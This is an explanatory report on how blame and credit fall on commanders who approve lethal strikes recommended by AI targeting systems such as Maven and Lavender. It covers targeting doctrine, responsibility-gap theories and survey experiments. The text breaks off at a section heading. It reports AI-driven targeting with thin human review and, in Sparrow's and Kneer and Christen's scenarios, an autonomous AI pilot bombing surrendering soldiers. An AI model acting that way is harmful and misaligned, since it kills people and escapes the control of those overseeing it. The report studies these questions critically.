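# Blame and credit for a commander who authorises a lethal strike on an AI system's recommendation

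## What happens when a commander authorises a strike that an AI system recommended

A military AI decision-support system is software that analyses intelligence data and recommends a target or an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. The United States relied on one such system, the Maven Smart System, in its 2026 war against Iran, and Israel has used two, Lavender and Gospel, in Gaza. Officers still authorise the attacks. When a strike kills the wrong people, or achieves what its planners hoped, citizens, military lawyers and policymakers judge the officer who approved it, but they are not all asking the same question. It is also not obvious what the officer did, because the approval is one step in a long process involving other people and software.

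### One strike, step by step

Suppose intelligence staff believe an enemy keeps missiles in a certain building. The six phases in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American targeting doctrine, begin before anyone has noticed the building. At that stage, the commander sets the priorities and the standard for identifying a target, and decides which officers may approve which attacks.

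Next, satellite pictures, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals feed into Maven, a system built by Palantir. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that it draws on more than 150 sources. On the user's screen, image-recognition software draws yellow boxes round possible targets and blue outlines round friendly forces and no-strike zones. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Maven has three core functions, which are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage afterwards. Accounts differ slightly on the role of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Defense One describes an interface that connects the other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Jon Lindsay, a former US naval intelligence officer writing for Georgia Tech (2026), says Claude helps planners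 sort the information and decide on targets and priorities.

An analyst checks what the software has found. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an example from a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers on duty to confirm the target. Once they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

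The missile building is a harder case than a tank in a field. Analysts open an electronic folder for it and add intelligence, planning and legal information in stages. A validation board then checks that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may shoot. Staff also consult the no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. The list can be out of date, and an outdated record is apparently how a girls' school in Minab, Iran, became a target in 2026. Other intelligence agencies can vet a doubtful target, but this is optional and leaves the risk with the commander, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff say the agencies' answers are meant "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

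Specialists next choose a weapon and estimate the civilian harm. Maven also has a tool that proposes aircraft and munitions for each target. Staff prepare an estimate for each type of weapon under consideration, because a smaller bomb may bring down one building and a larger one the whole street. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid anyone to base the decision on these estimates alone. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides instead of the military commander. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises throughout on the law and the rules of engagement but does not make the decision.

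The authorising commander can approve the strike, reject it, or approve it with changes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes targeting as "a command function requiring commander oversight". But at this point the commander normally receives a ranked list of targets and a briefing on the reasons behind it. The missile building is one line on that list, so a commander can authorise the strike without opening the building's folder.

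Units then receive their orders and plan the mission. Before anyone fires, somebody has to confirm that the object in view is the one on the list and that the reasons for attacking it still hold. Afterwards analysts assess the damage, which they can record in Maven, and recommend a second attack if the first fell short. This assessment covers only whether the strike worked, so a separate inquiry has to judge whether the commander should have ordered it.

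All of that describes deliberate targeting, where there is time to plan. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the usual lead time for aircraft as 72 hours. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan. The same checks apply in principle, but staff run them quickly and often in parallel. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* opens with an imagined case in which a chatbot has flagged a truck and told an artillery unit to take aim. The chatbot reports no civilian buildings nearby, but nobody has confirmed this by hand. The truck is about to disappear between two compounds, and the commander is looking at a button marked "APPROVE FIRE ORDER".

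### What Lavender and Gospel do

Maven mostly finds objects and places, whereas Lavender rates people. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with a researcher in international law and a computer scientist, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain that Lavender gives every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong, or be close, to an armed group such as the military wing of Hamas. It compares their phone data, movements, payments, family ties and other data with the patterns of known members. The technique, positive-unlabelled learning, uses confirmed examples of one class (militants) and a large group of people whose status is unknown. Someone then sets a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target. Gospel does a similar job for buildings and other structures. The results from both systems go into the schedules of the jets,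 drones, artillery and ground troops that carry out the attacks.

The threshold matters when assigning responsibility. Lowering it by a few points adds names to the list without any change in the evidence about those people, and the officer who sets it may not be the one who later approves a given strike.

Most of what outsiders know about how Lavender has been used comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the army had used the system to mark Gazans with little human oversight. His sources said the army marked up to 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war and knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held across the whole list, up to 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One source described spending about 20 seconds on a target,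 enough to check that it was a man. However, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, think the reports of decisions within seconds are likely incorrect.

### In the loop and on the loop

Maven, Lavender and Gospel are all decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Both can use the same recognition software, since a program that draws a yellow box for an analyst could also steer a missile. They differ in whether a person has to act between the software identifying a target and the attack.

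A human is said to be *in the loop* if nothing fires until that human authorises it, and *on the loop* if the system acts unless the human stops it. The commander with Maven's list is in the loop. An operator who has switched a Patriot air-defence battery to its automatic mode, and watches ready to intervene, is on the loop. The difference matters a good deal for blame, because an officer who does nothing through inattention prevents an attack when in the loop but lets one happen when on it.

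The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe only the human's position in the decision process. An officer in the loop who approves every recommendation as soon as it appears contributes about as much as an officer on the loop who never intervenes.

### How much work an approval involves

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, told a Pentagon briefing in April 2026 that "humans are always in the loop in this process" (The Morung Express, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*). His headquarters, US Central Command, had already insisted that the AI tools do not make targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human-rights groups, objected that the line between recommending a strike and carrying it out had become "dangerously thin" (a March 2026 article republished by Jewish World Review reports both Central Command's position and the coalition's).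 The two claims are compatible, because a human can make every decision while doing very little to reach it.

Time is the easiest part to measure. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), based on interviews and a visit to an exercise, found that about 20 soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, each decision would get 72 seconds of one soldier's attention if all 20 did nothing else. In the war against Iran, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of one roughly every four minutes, according to a Pentagon official's conference remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

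At such rates, a senior commander has little time to examine each case in person. The rates do not show how long any single review takes, because many officers work at once. Planners also build databases of thousands of possible targets before a war begins, so a strike approved in a minute may rest on months of preparation.

A commander's ability to judge a recommendation depends on the information available as well as the time. Twenty seconds may be enough to assess a clear photograph of a tank, but an hour is little help to an officer who sees only a score. According to Abraham, officers in the first phase of the Gaza war had no duty to examine the raw intelligence behind a Lavender recommendation or ask why the system had made it. A commander always has the formal power to refuse, but refusing has consequences in practice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders that removing one seemingly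 isolated target from a list may make the whole list ineffective.

Faster target identification also removes a limit on attacks that nobody had to impose deliberately. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives the example of people identifying 100 legitimate targets in a year by traditional methods and an AI system identifying 50 in a day. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. An army that can find only 100 targets a year will leave most others alone, whatever its commanders think. If it finds 50 new ones every day, a commander has to choose to hold back.

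### What there is to judge, and who judges it

Suppose the commander approves the strike on the missile building. The enemy had moved the missiles out two days earlier, and a family had since moved in. The strike kills four people.

The commander who authorises the strike is a cause of the resulting deaths, as are the analyst, the pilot and the engineers who built the recognition software. Whether the commander acted wrongly depends on what he or she knew and could have found out. An officer who inquired carefully and had good evidence may have done nothing wrong. Even if the approval was wrong, most of the blame may belong to a superior who allowed only 20 seconds per target and withheld the raw intelligence. Punishment also requires proof that someone broke a rule that carries a penalty, and much blameworthy conduct breaks no such rule.

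If the missiles had not been moved, the commander's conduct would be the same, but the question would be how much credit the commander, the analyst and the system that found the building each deserve.

Public support is different because it concerns the strike, the weapon or the policy rather than the commander. Whether or not people support the war, they can blame the commander for a sloppy check or find the commander faultless. A poll on whether people approve of a strike therefore cannot establish whom they would blame for it.

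Citizens judge the officer and the operation informally, and their opinions reach governments through votes, protests, polls and demands for an inquiry. Military lawyers advise before the strike and afterwards assess whether the commander complied with the law, usually one strike at a time. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, sees a danger in assessing strikes individually, arguing that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Policymakers (ministers, legislators and senior officials) decide which systems to buy, who may approve which targets, and whether to investigate. They also authorise strikes on the most sensitive targets themselves. In March 2026 the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, Steve Feinberg, directed that Maven become a permanent budgeted programme, which will affect how many recommendations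 commanders see for years.

### How a survey experiment works

Much of the evidence on blame and support comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story and compare the answers. Suppose one group reads that an AI system recommended the strike, another reads that a human analyst did, and nothing else differs. Because the groups were chosen at random, a gap between their answers larger than chance would produce is the effect of that one change. Kahn and colleagues, for instance, asked people to identify a target and then randomly gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. Their comparison of West Point cadets with the general public is weaker evidence, because people were not randomly assigned to be cadets.

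Researchers often report the gap as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). If people rate blame from 1 to 7, the averages are 4.75 and 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* = 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that about 69% of the more critical group give a harsher rating than the other group's average. At 0.2 the figure is about 58%, and with no effect it is 50%.

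## Theories of who deserves the blame and who will receive it

A survey experiment can measure how much people blame a commander but not how much blame the commander deserves, since most people could be wrong about that. Philosophers have mostly written about what commanders deserve, and psychologists and social scientists about what people do after something has gone wrong. The two questions are easy to confuse because, for example, calling a commander a scapegoat means claiming both that people blamed the commander and that the commander deserved less blame.

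### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly take the blame. The phrase comes from a 2004 article about learning machines in general: Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, discussed lifts, a toy robot and a program that diagnoses lung cancer. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. Sparrow imagined an uncrewed aircraft, directed by AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so whom should the court try? (Kneer and Christen later put Sparrow's case to members of the public.)

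Put together, the argument from the two articles runs like this:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a free choice between alternatives.
3. Programmers do not control which targets an autonomous weapon picks, because it learns from experience and may act in ways they could not predict.
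4. The commander who sends the weapon out does not control that choice either.
5. The machine cannot be responsible, because punishment means nothing to a thing that cannot suffer.
6. So when the weapon kills unjustly, nobody is responsible.
7. So armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow's premises about control and learning are also in Matthias, who drew a different conclusion from them. Sparrow would give up the weapons, but Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to find some way to deal with the gap in its morals and laws.

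Premise 4, about the commander, is the one that matters here, and Sparrow's defence of it is not very secure. Sparrow accepts that ordinary unpredictability excuses nobody. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that a shell may land off target, and is responsible if one does. Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons differ because they choose, so the officer's orders influence what they do without determining it. Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear responsibility themselves. But Sparrow admits that the sense in which the machine "could" do otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious". If a program's choice is only one more source of unpredictability, the officer seems to be responsible for the result, just as with artillery.

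### A commander who approved the target

Sparrow's officer launches a weapon and finds out afterwards what it attacked, whereas the commander who approved the strike on the missile building knew which building it was and could have said no. Sparrow grants that requiring human approval for every use of lethal force avoids the problem of assigning responsibility in the short to medium term, though he expects the speed of combat to eventually force humans out of the decision. He also thinks a version of the problem returns whenever people make the final decision but rely crucially on an AI system's decisions. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns raw sensor data into icons marked friend or foe. He leaves open whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong.

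The pilot lacks knowledge. A commander who can refuse a strike has the free choice that premise 2 requires, but may not have the facts. Matthias thinks human supervision fails when the machine has better information than the operator or works too fast. In a footnote on the cancer program, he considers having an expert verify each diagnosis, but dismisses the idea because nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available.

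That conclusion is too hasty for military targeting. Finding one tank in thousands of satellite images takes much longer than confirming it once software has located it, so a person can properly check the result and the army still saves time. Checking a Lavender score, however, would require an officer to redo much of the intelligence work. The responsibility gap argument is therefore stronger for a commander who receives a score than for one who receives a picture.

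Devitt (2022), in a chapter on civilian harm caused by teams of humans and AI, holds that people are blameworthy only if they understand their situation, can intervene and are really free to decide. Someone who was badly informed escapes blame unless their own actions kept them uninformed. On this view, a commander who had an hour to read the intelligence folder and never opened it is much more to blame than one whose headquarters withheld the raw intelligence.

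### Command as control over a risk

One reply to Sparrow is that command confers control, even over an autonomous weapon. On this view, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would follow from giving some order and would not occur without that order. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon on patrol therefore controls whether anyone in the area faces the risk of attack, but not whether the weapon hits one particular truck, since in slightly different circumstances it would have hit another. Similarly, someone who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random cannot choose which one dies, but nobody would excuse them for that reason.

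The reply works even better for the authorising commander, whose order names a building and whose approval decides whether it is hit. The commander cannot control whether a family has moved in, but can choose whether to run the risk that one has. The commander can also know the size of that risk in advance. An officer who knew of Lavender's reported error rate of about 10%, and approved 100 names without any check that caught errors, should have expected about ten of them to be mistakes, without knowing which.

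Control of this kind makes a commander answerable, meaning that others may demand an explanation, but blame requires more. The head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers out in dangerous weather, and loses one, has to explain the decision but may have done nothing wrong. Whether the commander in the missile case did anything wrong depends on the evidence available, the duties of the post and how carefully the commander weighed the risk. A defender of the responsibility gap could also argue that the commander had no idea the system was unreliable. The usual reply is that everybody knows targeting sometimes goes wrong, but a commander can know this without knowing that one name in ten is a mistake.

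Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, argues from military practice that existing ideas of shared and command responsibility are enough. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and shot her parents and sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and stayed on duty. Schieman blames the superiors for this but does not think their blame reduces Green's guilt. If that is right, a careless engineer or analyst does not automatically make the commander less blameworthy, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks to the chain of command to distribute responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

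*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) suggests that a commander who refuses to use an AI system that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also have dirty hands.

### Tracking and tracing

A person can be in the loop and contribute almost nothing. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) therefore proposes two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing, for human control that can support moral responsibility.

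Tracking requires the decision-making system, people and software together, to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. The test is whether the result would have changed if the relevant facts had been different. In one example, an image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave right answers for the wrong reason and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

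For the missile building, the test is whether the recommendation would have disappeared once the missiles had gone or a family had moved in. It remained after both changes. One miss does not prove that tracking failed, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require reasonable reliability, not perfection. A commander who orders fresh drone footage gives the whole system a way to detect the family, even if the software has none, but spending twenty seconds confirming that the building matches its photograph would not help.

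Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do, or is in a position to, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The failure can precede the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a commander with 20 seconds per target may be unable to judge any of them properly, and the blame may trace back to the commander's earlier decision to work under those conditions. It may also trace back to the superior who imposed them. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible.

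They also describe how a gap could open even if everyone acts in good faith. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that the moral decisions belong to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the system because they lack training, so nobody both understands the system and feels responsible for the moral decisions. Their example is an autonomous weapon, but the same gap could easily open with a ranked list of targets.

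### The search for a culprit

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* starts from evidence that people are natural retributivists. When someone suffers harm, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and they want the punishment to fit the guilt. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. But a robot is not an appropriate target for punishment, and often its makers won't be either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless or grossly negligent about it. People will want to punish someone and find nobody who deserves it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

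Danaher sets military cases aside and says that remotely piloted drones create no gap, because their human controllers can take the blame. A strike authorised by a commander looks more like the drone case than the robot case, but a partial gap is still possible. Danaher thinks ordinary negligence is too slight a fault for retributive punishment, so if four people die and the commander was only a little careless, the public may want much more punishment than the commander deserves. Danaher warns of such scapegoating and gives the example of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Americans executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes.

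*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, a 2020 reply, challenges the desire for retribution itself. It uses a debunking argument, which explains where an intuition comes from in a way that gives us less reason to trust it. This could change what we think the commander deserves, but it would not stop people from wanting to punish the commander.

### The moral crumple zone

Danaher expects a search for someone to blame, and Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how it tends to end with a person who had little control over the automated system that failed. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technological system. A column in The Observer gives three examples: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the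 safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

Elish worked from well-known accidents and their press coverage. These cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, since accidents in which the manufacturer took the blame would not have made good examples. The blame also might not fall on the commander. Elish expects it to fall on the nearest human operator, who after a strike could be the analyst who confirmed the target or the soldier who fired. Devitt likewise expects society to punish operators while those who build and deploy the systems face little accountability, and calls these operators "cooked apples", good people whom an institution has put in an impossible position.

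Calling someone a moral crumple zone is partly a moral judgement. A commander who receives a lot of blame fits the description only if they actually had little control, so harsh blame ratings in an experiment are not enough to show that the commander is a crumple zone.

### How people arrive at blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) gives the most detailed account of the psychology, the path model, which describes blame as a sequence of judgements. People first notice that an event has broken a norm, for instance that a strike has killed four civilians. They then ask whether an agent caused it. If they think one did, they ask whether the agent did it intentionally, and their answer determines which judgement comes next.

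If the act was intentional, people look at the agent's reasons. In an earlier version of the model, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) say that blame is minimal when those reasons justify the act and maximal when they do not. If the act was unintentional, people ask whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and then whether the agent could have (capacity).

The missile strike fits both branches, depending on how people describe it. The commander destroyed the building on purpose but did not mean to kill a family. People who think of the event as the attack will ask whether the commander's reasons were good enough, and a recommendation from a system with a good record may count as one. People who think of it as the deaths will ask whether the commander had a duty to check for civilians, and enough time and information to do so. The AI recommendation can therefore justify the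 commander on the first branch and, on the second, reduce what the commander could have prevented. It can also increase blame if people think an officer who uses such software has a stronger duty to check it.

The software itself may receive little blame. Stafford (2015) points out in *Persuasive blame and third party blame* that blame in this model always falls on an agent, never an object, so how much the system receives depends largely on whether people see it as an agent. Danaher cites an experiment in which people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomy it had.

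Other psychologists doubt that the sequence is so orderly. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that blame and causal judgement may influence each other. Someone already angry with the commander may keep thinking that the family would be alive if the commander had asked for new footage, and so come to see the commander as the main cause. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that victim blaming may be an exception to standard models of this kind. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, however, describes how communities expect people to justify blame with evidence, and an angry citizen who has to give reasons may go back over the steps more carefully.

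### What each theory predicts

Most of these theories were developed for other cases, so their predictions for an authorising commander are inferences. Review may also be thin for two different reasons: the commander skipped an available check, or a superior left no time or information for one.

| Theory | Kind of blame | As the machine's share grows | As human review becomes thinner |
|---|---|---|---|
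| Responsibility gap | Deserved | Falls, once the commander can no longer know or control what matters | Falls if the commander had no way to find out more |
| Control over a risk | Deserved | Changes little, because the commander still decides whether to run the risk | Rises if the commander skipped a check; superiors deserve more if they ruled it out |
| Tracking and tracing | Deserved | Need not change, if people and software together still respond to moral reasons and someone understands the system | Traces back to whoever chose or accepted the thin review, and possibly to nobody |
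| Retribution gap | Received | The wish to punish someone stays strong, so the commander may get more than is deserved | No direct prediction, though a recorded approval makes the commander easy to find |
| Moral crumple zone | Received | Falls more slowly than the commander's control does, or not at all | Stays high even when others imposed the thin review, but may land on an analyst or operator |
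| Path model | Received | Falls if people accept the advice as a justification or think it left the commander less able to prevent the harm | Rises if the commander could have checked and did not; falls if a check was impossible |

These theories will be hard to separate in an experiment that changes only the machine's share, because several of them allow the commander's blame to fall slightly or stay the same. A better test would keep the strike and the deaths the same and vary who caused the review to be cursory. If people follow the path model, they should blame a commander who ignored an available folder much more than one whose superior allowed only 20 seconds for review. If they blame both about equally, that would be better evidence of a moral crumple zone than a high blame rating for either one.

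## Experiments that vary the machine's share in the decision

When a machine takes over more of a decision, people might blame the human less, because the human controlled less of it. They might also blame the human as much as before, as Elish's moral crumple zone would suggest. Experiments have found both, and in one, people held the human more responsible. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the human's job and what the machine replaces vary between experiments.

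### An operator who hands over control

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, report three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. They varied how control was divided between human and machine, up to full machine autonomy, and measured support for using force, trust in the system and how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less as the machine's autonomy increased.

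The trust ratings suggest why. In the path model, someone who relied on a machine may receive less blame because its advice justified the act, or because they could not have prevented the harm. Respondents' trust in the system's reliability hardly changed with its autonomy, so they probably didn't see the more autonomous systems' advice as a much better justification. The simpler explanation is that operators of more autonomous systems do less and so have less ability to prevent harm.

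This counts against the crudest version of the moral crumple zone, in which the operator takes all the blame however little control they have. It doesn't refute Elish, who can accept that the operator's blame decreases as long as their control decreases faster. Testing this would require measuring how much blame an operator with almost no control still receives.

Research on driverless cars has produced results similar to those of Zwald and colleagues. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, review several studies in which automation reduced blame of the driver and increased blame of the manufacturer. Their own military experiment, however, found no such shift in blame.

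In one experiment, 282 participants read about an armed humanoid robot. One version of the description gave the robot better sensors, recognition and navigation than the other, and the versions also differed in how closely a human oversaw it. In the story, a commanding officer orders a technical operator to deploy the robot in a raid on a terrorist's compound. The robot fires its machine gun in circumstances that the story leaves unclear, and a civilian girl later dies of her wounds. Participants then rated how much the robot, the officer and the operator were to blame, on scales from 1 to 7.

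Participants blamed the more sophisticated robot more than the simpler one, 3.53 against 2.95 (*d* = 0.33). Average blame for the officer was 5.03 with the simpler robot and 5.02 with the more sophisticated one. Blame for the operator fell from 4.90 to 4.73, a small drop (*d* = 0.10) that could easily be due to chance. Dawtry and Callan had already found something similar in a study of 145 people and 24 kinds of accident. Calling equipment an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine" made people blame it more, but they blamed the safety manager just as much.

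The operator's blame fell in Zwald and colleagues' study but not in Dawtry and Callan's. One reason may be that Zwald and colleagues' comparison went as far as full machine autonomy, whereas both of Dawtry and Callan's robots fired without a human pulling the trigger. Dawtry and Callan's sample was also too small to reliably detect a slight effect. By their own calculation, it gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.33, so they could easily have missed a real drop of 0.1 or 0.2.

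### A general who sends an AI pilot

The officer who orders a mission resembles the authorising commander more than the operator does. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) asked about such an officer, using Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers.

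In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot bombs surrendering soldiers, killing all of them. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Everyone rated how morally responsible the pilot was, and then the general, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each of these questions followed one about causal responsibility, partly to get participants to keep the two ideas apart.

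People held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods, with an average effect of *d* = 0.65. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 74% of those who read about the AI pilot rated the general above the average for those who read about Woods. American and German participants rated the general around the middle of the scale for sending Woods and clearly above it for sending the AI. Japanese participants rated the general above the middle in both cases.

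Participants did not think the bombing itself was any worse when an AI did it. The general's rating changed, and so did the pilot's. Woods, the human pilot, was rated much higher than EMEX2, the AI (*d* = 0.89), though EMEX2's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. Sparrow had expected people to resist holding a machine morally responsible, but on average they did not.

Kneer and Christen also averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general to see how much responsibility people assigned to the two together. The table gives the size of each difference by country. The whole-sample figures come from Kneer and Christen's 2023 draft.

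| Sample | General (higher with the AI pilot) | Pilot (higher for the human) | Pilot and general averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Japan | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Germany | 0.73 | 1.22 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.16 |

None of the differences in the last column passes the usual test, which is that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. The total may stay roughly the same, with the general taking on the responsibility that the AI pilot doesn't bear, but the study could have missed a small difference. The draft gives the chance of detecting a medium effect of 0.5 as over 99%, but by the same kind of calculation, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 was only about 40%. In every country the pilot's gap is also larger than the general's, which suggests that a little responsibility is lost when the pilot is an AI,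 perhaps more than a little in Germany.

In one sentence of the published article, Kneer and Christen write that people "partly exculpate" humans higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system. They refer to the general's ratings, but those ratings show the opposite. They had made the same claim in the draft's abstract. In the published conclusion, they write instead that people are willing to hold humans responsible for harm that AI systems cause on their watch, which is what the data show.

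The sentence may be left over from a different comparison elsewhere in the article. The general who sends the AI gets a lower rating than Woods does for dropping the bomb, so the most responsible human in the AI version is judged less harshly than the most responsible human in the other. But these two people have different jobs, and nobody excused the general for using an AI.

People may have judged the general more harshly because they wanted a human to answer for the deaths and the general was the only one left. Or they may have thought it reckless to give a bomber to a machine, in which case the general did something worse in the AI version. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which have different implications for a commander who uses Maven. The first would apply however familiar the software became, while the second might weaken once every headquarters had it. Under either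 explanation, the person giving the orders may not feel a difference, since participants in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* felt about equally responsible whether they commanded a human or a robot.

### Replacing the officer's work or the subordinate's

Zwald and colleagues found that a human was blamed less when the machine did more, while Kneer and Christen found that the human was held more responsible. Both can be right, because the machine takes over a different person's work in each study. In Zwald and colleagues' American study, it does work that the operator would otherwise have done, so the operator has less control and gets less blame. In Kneer and Christen's study, General Smith chooses the mission and sends the pilot, whether that pilot is a human or a machine. When it is a machine, the general loses only a subordinate who would have carried much of the responsibility.

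A commander who approves a strike on the missile building could get less blame or more, depending on whose work the software takes over. If the commander used to study the satellite images and pick the targets, but now only approves a list made by software, the commander resembles the drone operator and should get less blame than before. If an analyst used to pick the targets for the commander to approve, and software replaces the analyst, the commander resembles General Smith and should get more blame.

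In real headquarters, AI probably takes over work from both subordinates and the commander. Maven mostly replaces subordinates, which suggests more blame for the commander, but the pace it makes possible also takes away some of the commander's own judgement. It isn't obvious which effect on blame would be larger.

Dawtry and Callan found no change in the officer's blame between the two versions of their scenario, which also fits this account. In both versions the officer sends a robot through the same human operator, so neither version removes a person.

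However, this is an explanation after the fact, and the studies differ in other ways that could matter. The drone operator was involved in a mistake, while General Smith's pilot deliberately committed a war crime. People may respond to a mistake mainly by asking what the operator could have prevented, and to a crime by looking for the person who put the criminal in a position to commit it. One study also asked about blame and the other about moral responsibility, and a superior can be responsible for a subordinate without being much to blame. A proper test would make both substitutions in the same story.

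### Whether blaming the machine spares the human

If the general takes on the blame that the AI pilot avoids, then blame behaves a bit as if someone has to bear it. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) tested this more directly in three studies with 628 people in total. In stories about driving, medicine and the military, a human and a machine acted independently, and each either broke a norm or kept to it. People blamed whichever one broke the norm, and the effect was the same for humans and machines. In the third study, blaming one more meant blaming the other less, regardless of which was the human.

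This leads to a different prediction about the commander from Kneer and Christen's. If people blame a faulty AI system as much as a faulty analyst, the system should reduce the commander's blame by just as much, so replacing the analyst with it would leave the commander's blame unchanged. The commander would get more blame only if people blamed the software less than they would a person, as Kneer and Christen's participants did with the AI pilot.

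But in Meier and colleagues' stories, the human and the machine work side by side and neither has to approve what the other does, whereas a commander has to approve the AI's recommendation. If the AI wrongly lists the missile building, the commander's review should have caught the error, so blaming the machine may be a poor defence.

The way researchers ask about responsibility can also make blaming one party appear to reduce the blame on another. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, the average responsibility scores were 40.5 for the programmer, 34.8 for the company, 16.9 for the government and 7.8 for the AI. These add up to 100, so participants were evidently dividing a fixed total. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it more responsibility and the company less. Part of that pattern results from the scoring method, because when the total is fixed, any increase for one party has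 to come from another.

Dawtry and Callan used a separate scale for each party, so people could blame everyone. People blamed the more sophisticated robot 0.58 points more, and the officer 0.01 points less. Those who blamed the officer heavily also tended to blame the operator heavily (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match). These results look more like Schieman's view that blaming Steven Green's superiors took nothing away from Green's own blame. Some of the correlation may arise only because some people are harsher than others, but that would not easily explain why the officer's average blame barely changed.

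### Delegating a task and answering for the result

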